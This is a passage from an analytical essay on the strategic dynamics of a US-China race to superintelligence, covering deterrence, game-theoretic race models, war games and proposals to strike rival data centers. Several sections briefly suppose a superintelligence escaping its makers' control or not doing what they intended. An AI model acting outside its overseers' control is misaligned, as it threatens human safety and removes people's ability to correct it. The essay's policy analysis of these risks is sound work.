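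The assumption of sudden progress is also a reason to doubt that a rival would attack. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on this assumption, because otherwise the advantage would not be decisive. But the more sudden the progress, the less warning a rival gets. They say the attack would have to come before the project succeeded, so the attacker would have to act on a forecast, when the project might look much like any other. Governments have usually hesitated to start wars with nuclear powers on the basis of forecasts.

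An attacker would also have to believe the war would remain limited. Katzke and Futerman suggest a state might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons and hope that the United States would not retaliate with full force. Nitze's scenario depended on a similar hope, and Robert Jervis's objection applies here too. A government desperate enough to attack out of fear of domination would be trusting its opponent to stay calm after losing its most important national project.

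These objections make an attack less likely than *The Manhattan Trap* implies, but they don't make a race safe. At the risk levels in the table, even a moderate chance that the rival will succeed can make an attack look worthwhile.

### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Whether a state would attack a rival's AI project depends largely on whether AI could let one nuclear power disarm another. If it couldn't, the country losing the race would still have a deterrent, and the arguments for racing regardless of the risks and for a desperate attack would both be much weaker. In *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered whether AI could find submarines and mobile missiles, disable the command systems that carry a launch order, or make missile defenses effective. They doubted that it would end mutual deterrence any time soon.

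Submarines are the hardest part of the problem. Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 66 percent chance of destroying all four. Raising that to 99 percent would require about a 99.75 percent chance against each. One survivor could be enough to deter an attack, since the average American missile submarine carried nearly 150 warheads in 1983. But the chances may not be independent, because a sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same type. The attacker's chance of destroying all four could therefore be closer to 90 percent.

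Disabling the command system would take fewer weapons, but the attacker would have to block every backup at once, including any it had not discovered. It could not test the attack without revealing it. If the attack failed, the other side might launch its missiles for fear of losing the ability to.

AI might design a much better missile interceptor, but factories would still have to build it in large numbers, and the rival could see the buildup and add warheads or decoys. Missile defenses would be more useful against the few missiles that survived a first strike than against an entire force, so the greatest danger would come from a country that improved both its sensors and its defenses.

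Two of these three routes to disarming a rival, finding its submarines and intercepting its missiles, need a lot of new hardware. Even a superintelligence would need time to get sensors into the ocean and interceptors onto launch pads, and other countries would use that time to respond. This conflicts with the assumption of a sudden and decisive advantage. The third route, attacking command systems, might be possible through software alone.

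A government may still fear for its deterrent, even if the fear is exaggerated. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia, so it has more reason to worry about losing them. It could respond by building more weapons or by adopting a policy of launching them on warning of an attack. Either would be safer for China than attacking American data centers, but launch on warning would increase the risk of an accidental war. American planners considered this policy for their own silo-based missiles.

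### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

A country might have to join a dangerous race because its rivals will race anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which joining is rational. The United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which the United States considers just as bad. It therefore prefers to build one itself.

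The example leaves out the danger of war that their paper emphasizes. If racing also carries more than an 11 percent chance of provoking a ruinous war, the total risk rises above 20 percent, and the United States is better off holding back. Small changes in these estimates, which no one can make precisely, would therefore reverse the decision.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is really a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it thinks the other will too. Their illustration gives a country these payoffs:

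| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, a country gets 10 from holding back and 2 from racing, and if the rival races, it gets 0 from holding back and 1 from racing. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back yields 10p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), so the country should hold back if p is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, the two countries would need very little trust in each other to hold back.

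The result depends on two illustrative payoffs, one of which is the 2 that a country gets for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the country would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival was holding back before it held back too. If it were more than 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both would prefer that neither raced. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) describes a study that found the race to AGI could become a prisoner's dilemma.

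The payoff for holding back while the rival races also matters. It is 0, only one point worse than the payoff when both countries race. If it were −10, the country would need to be about 58 percent sure that its rival would hold back. People who favor racing think that being left behind would be a catastrophe, while Katzke and Futerman think that a mutual race would be nearly as catastrophic. Their case rests on the dangers of war, loss of control, and the power that superintelligence would give to the few people who controlled it, even in a democracy. If all three dangers are as serious as Katzke and Futerman believe, winning alone is worth little, and the race is a trust dilemma.

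The two models therefore differ in how good they assume winning would be. Game theory cannot determine that, because it depends on how hard superintelligence is to control and what its owner would do with it.

### Checking whether a rival is holding back

In a trust dilemma, even imperfect inspection can be useful, because it only has to make each side confident enough. But inspectors may also learn things the inspected country wants to keep secret. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control is easiest when a military technology looks different from its civilian versions and the economy does not depend on it.

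Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. It would need the largest data centers, which other countries could observe without sending inspectors, and no economy would yet depend on it. They admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or greatly reduce the compute it requires.

Their argument is more convincing for a secret government project than for how companies now develop AI. Anthropic and its competitors train frontier models to sell, and use the same models to help research their successors. An inspector could count the chips in a data center without knowing whether the next model would be another product or the start of a decisive lead. The missile launchers limited by treaties were much easier to count. A limit on the largest training runs might still work for a time, as long as the size of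 a run remained a fair guide to its danger.

### What race models add

Formal models of AI races go back to a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first circulated in 2013. In their model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety precautions from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. If the winner's precaution level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. Another number, e, measures enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the result is safe, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

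Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. As long as Δ is less than e, the leader's precautions in equilibrium are

s = Δ/e

The leader limits its precautions because, if it took any more, its rival would do better by dropping enough of its own to win. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes precautions of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. Raising the lead to 0.6 lowers that chance to 25 percent, while halving the enmity instead lowers it to 50 percent.

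The model supports both sides of the policy debate. A longer lead makes the leader more careful, as Anthropic argues, but so does less hostility between teams. The model also suggests that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about one another, because a follower that knows it is only slightly behind will cut corners to overtake. MAIM and arms control both require countries to observe each other's progress. However, the model does not show that either would fail, because its teams cannot attack each other or sign a treaty.

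The more recent *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) adds some of these possibilities. It analyzes a series of games, the later of which include shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation or AI that does not do what its makers intended. Fear of these risks could make the countries willing to cooperate to stop the technology from spreading, even if their relations do not improve. Lowering the value of winning alone in the trust dilemma has the same effect.

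These models all take each country's goals as given. They can show which beliefs would lead to an attack or a race, but not whether Chinese or American leaders hold those beliefs.

### A war game about an AI race

War games let people make choices that a formal model leaves out. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported in 2024 on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. They drew on facilitators' experience running 43 games over four years.

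Katzke and Futerman report that players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argued that this happened because a country without a treaty protecting its independence could see a rival's use of very powerful AI as a threat to its existence, and would probably feel justified in attacking. This finding fits the logic of *The Manhattan Trap* and came from people making choices under pressure rather than from equations.

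War games are weak evidence of what governments would do. The designers decide how powerful AI becomes and how quickly, so if they give the winner of the race an overwhelming advantage, the losers have a strong reason to attack. Players also know that they won't suffer the consequences of a war they start. The games are more useful for revealing options and misunderstandings that planners had overlooked than for estimating how often a real race would lead to war.

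### Restraint and resilience

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, has argued for restraint and resilience rather than a system of mutual sabotage. Threats of sabotage could make each country more suspicious of the other, and an accident at a data center might look like an attack. A country that expected an imminent attack on its project would also have a reason to finish faster.

Restraint would make a rival think it was less likely to lose its independence soon, and resilience would limit the damage a rival could do even if its AI project succeeded. But the effects of resilience depend on what is protected. Submarines that AI cannot find reassure their owner without threatening anyone's data centers. Making data centers impossible to disable would protect any AI project from sabotage, including one meant to dominate other countries. A strategy of resilience should therefore begin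 with nuclear forces and the networks that run power grids and hospitals.

In another paper, RAND researchers concluded that some cooperation would probably leave both the United States and China better able to avoid an unwanted war, though it would take deliberate diplomacy. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps makes the unusual argument that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. Shortening the period of uncertainty makes some sense if the danger comes from not knowing what AGI can do, but if AGI really will give one side an overwhelming advantage, a faster race would only bring that danger closer.

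### Proposals to consider striking data centers

In a 2023 article in Time, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems that would apply to every country. He said governments should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce it. Katzke and Futerman replied that countries that understood the dangers of a race would have little reason to break an agreement, so such enforcement would probably be unnecessary.

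In August 2026, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The paper assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, but does not predict when it will arrive. One of its nine recommendations is that the U.S. government rehearse a scenario in which China is nearing AGI, to work out how and under what circumstances the United States might intervene.

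Stokes argues that if a surprise breakthrough brought China to AGI or close to it before the United States, the American government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system. These strikes could come before China had AGI, which would make them preventive. American agencies would have to decide which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and to weigh the risk of a general war.

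The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, is accurate, but Stokes did not recommend bombing China now. He considers strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French site Developpez.com. He also discusses diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks, and Wilkins reports that he thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

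Stokes's own analysis gives reasons to doubt that it would ever be clear whether the condition for a strike had been met. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable". Stokes wants the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start determining what intelligence would justify extreme measures, which is sensible if a president may one day have to decide. But if AGI arrives gradually and unobserved, that intelligence may not exist. American analysts misjudged China's first bomb in 1964, and a bomb is easier to define than AGI.

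It is also unclear why AGI should be the trigger. According to CNAS, a country that built AGI would not automatically dominate its rivals, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. If so, the United States would have time to respond after China succeeded. The report also says that AGI is not yet the main goal of China's AI community and might never be. Only a belief that AGI would lead almost immediately to an irreversible advantage could justify the risk of war, and the report gives several reasons to doubt that it would.

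William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to consider attacking data centers because of what China might do with them later. That objection is strongest against a strike before China has AGI. Stokes could answer that a strike might no longer work after China has AGI. This is the usual difficulty with preventive action, since waiting for better evidence reduces the chance to act on it.

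As one alternative, Stokes recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. That would leave China with its technology but deny it a monopoly. He concedes that American intelligence agencies have not been organized for this sort of spying in decades. Theft carries less risk of war than bombing, and both countries would have less reason to attack if they expected to be able to copy each other's work. Such copying would also let dangerous systems spread more easily.

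Data centers have already come under military attack. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes how Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a third facility in Bahrain in March 2026. Iran then published a list of dozens of other targets belonging to American technology companies. Iran was retaliating in a war already under way, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Most past attacks on nuclear facilities also happened in wartime. A war over Taiwan could likewise make American and Chinese data centers targets, even if neither government would have gone to war over AI.
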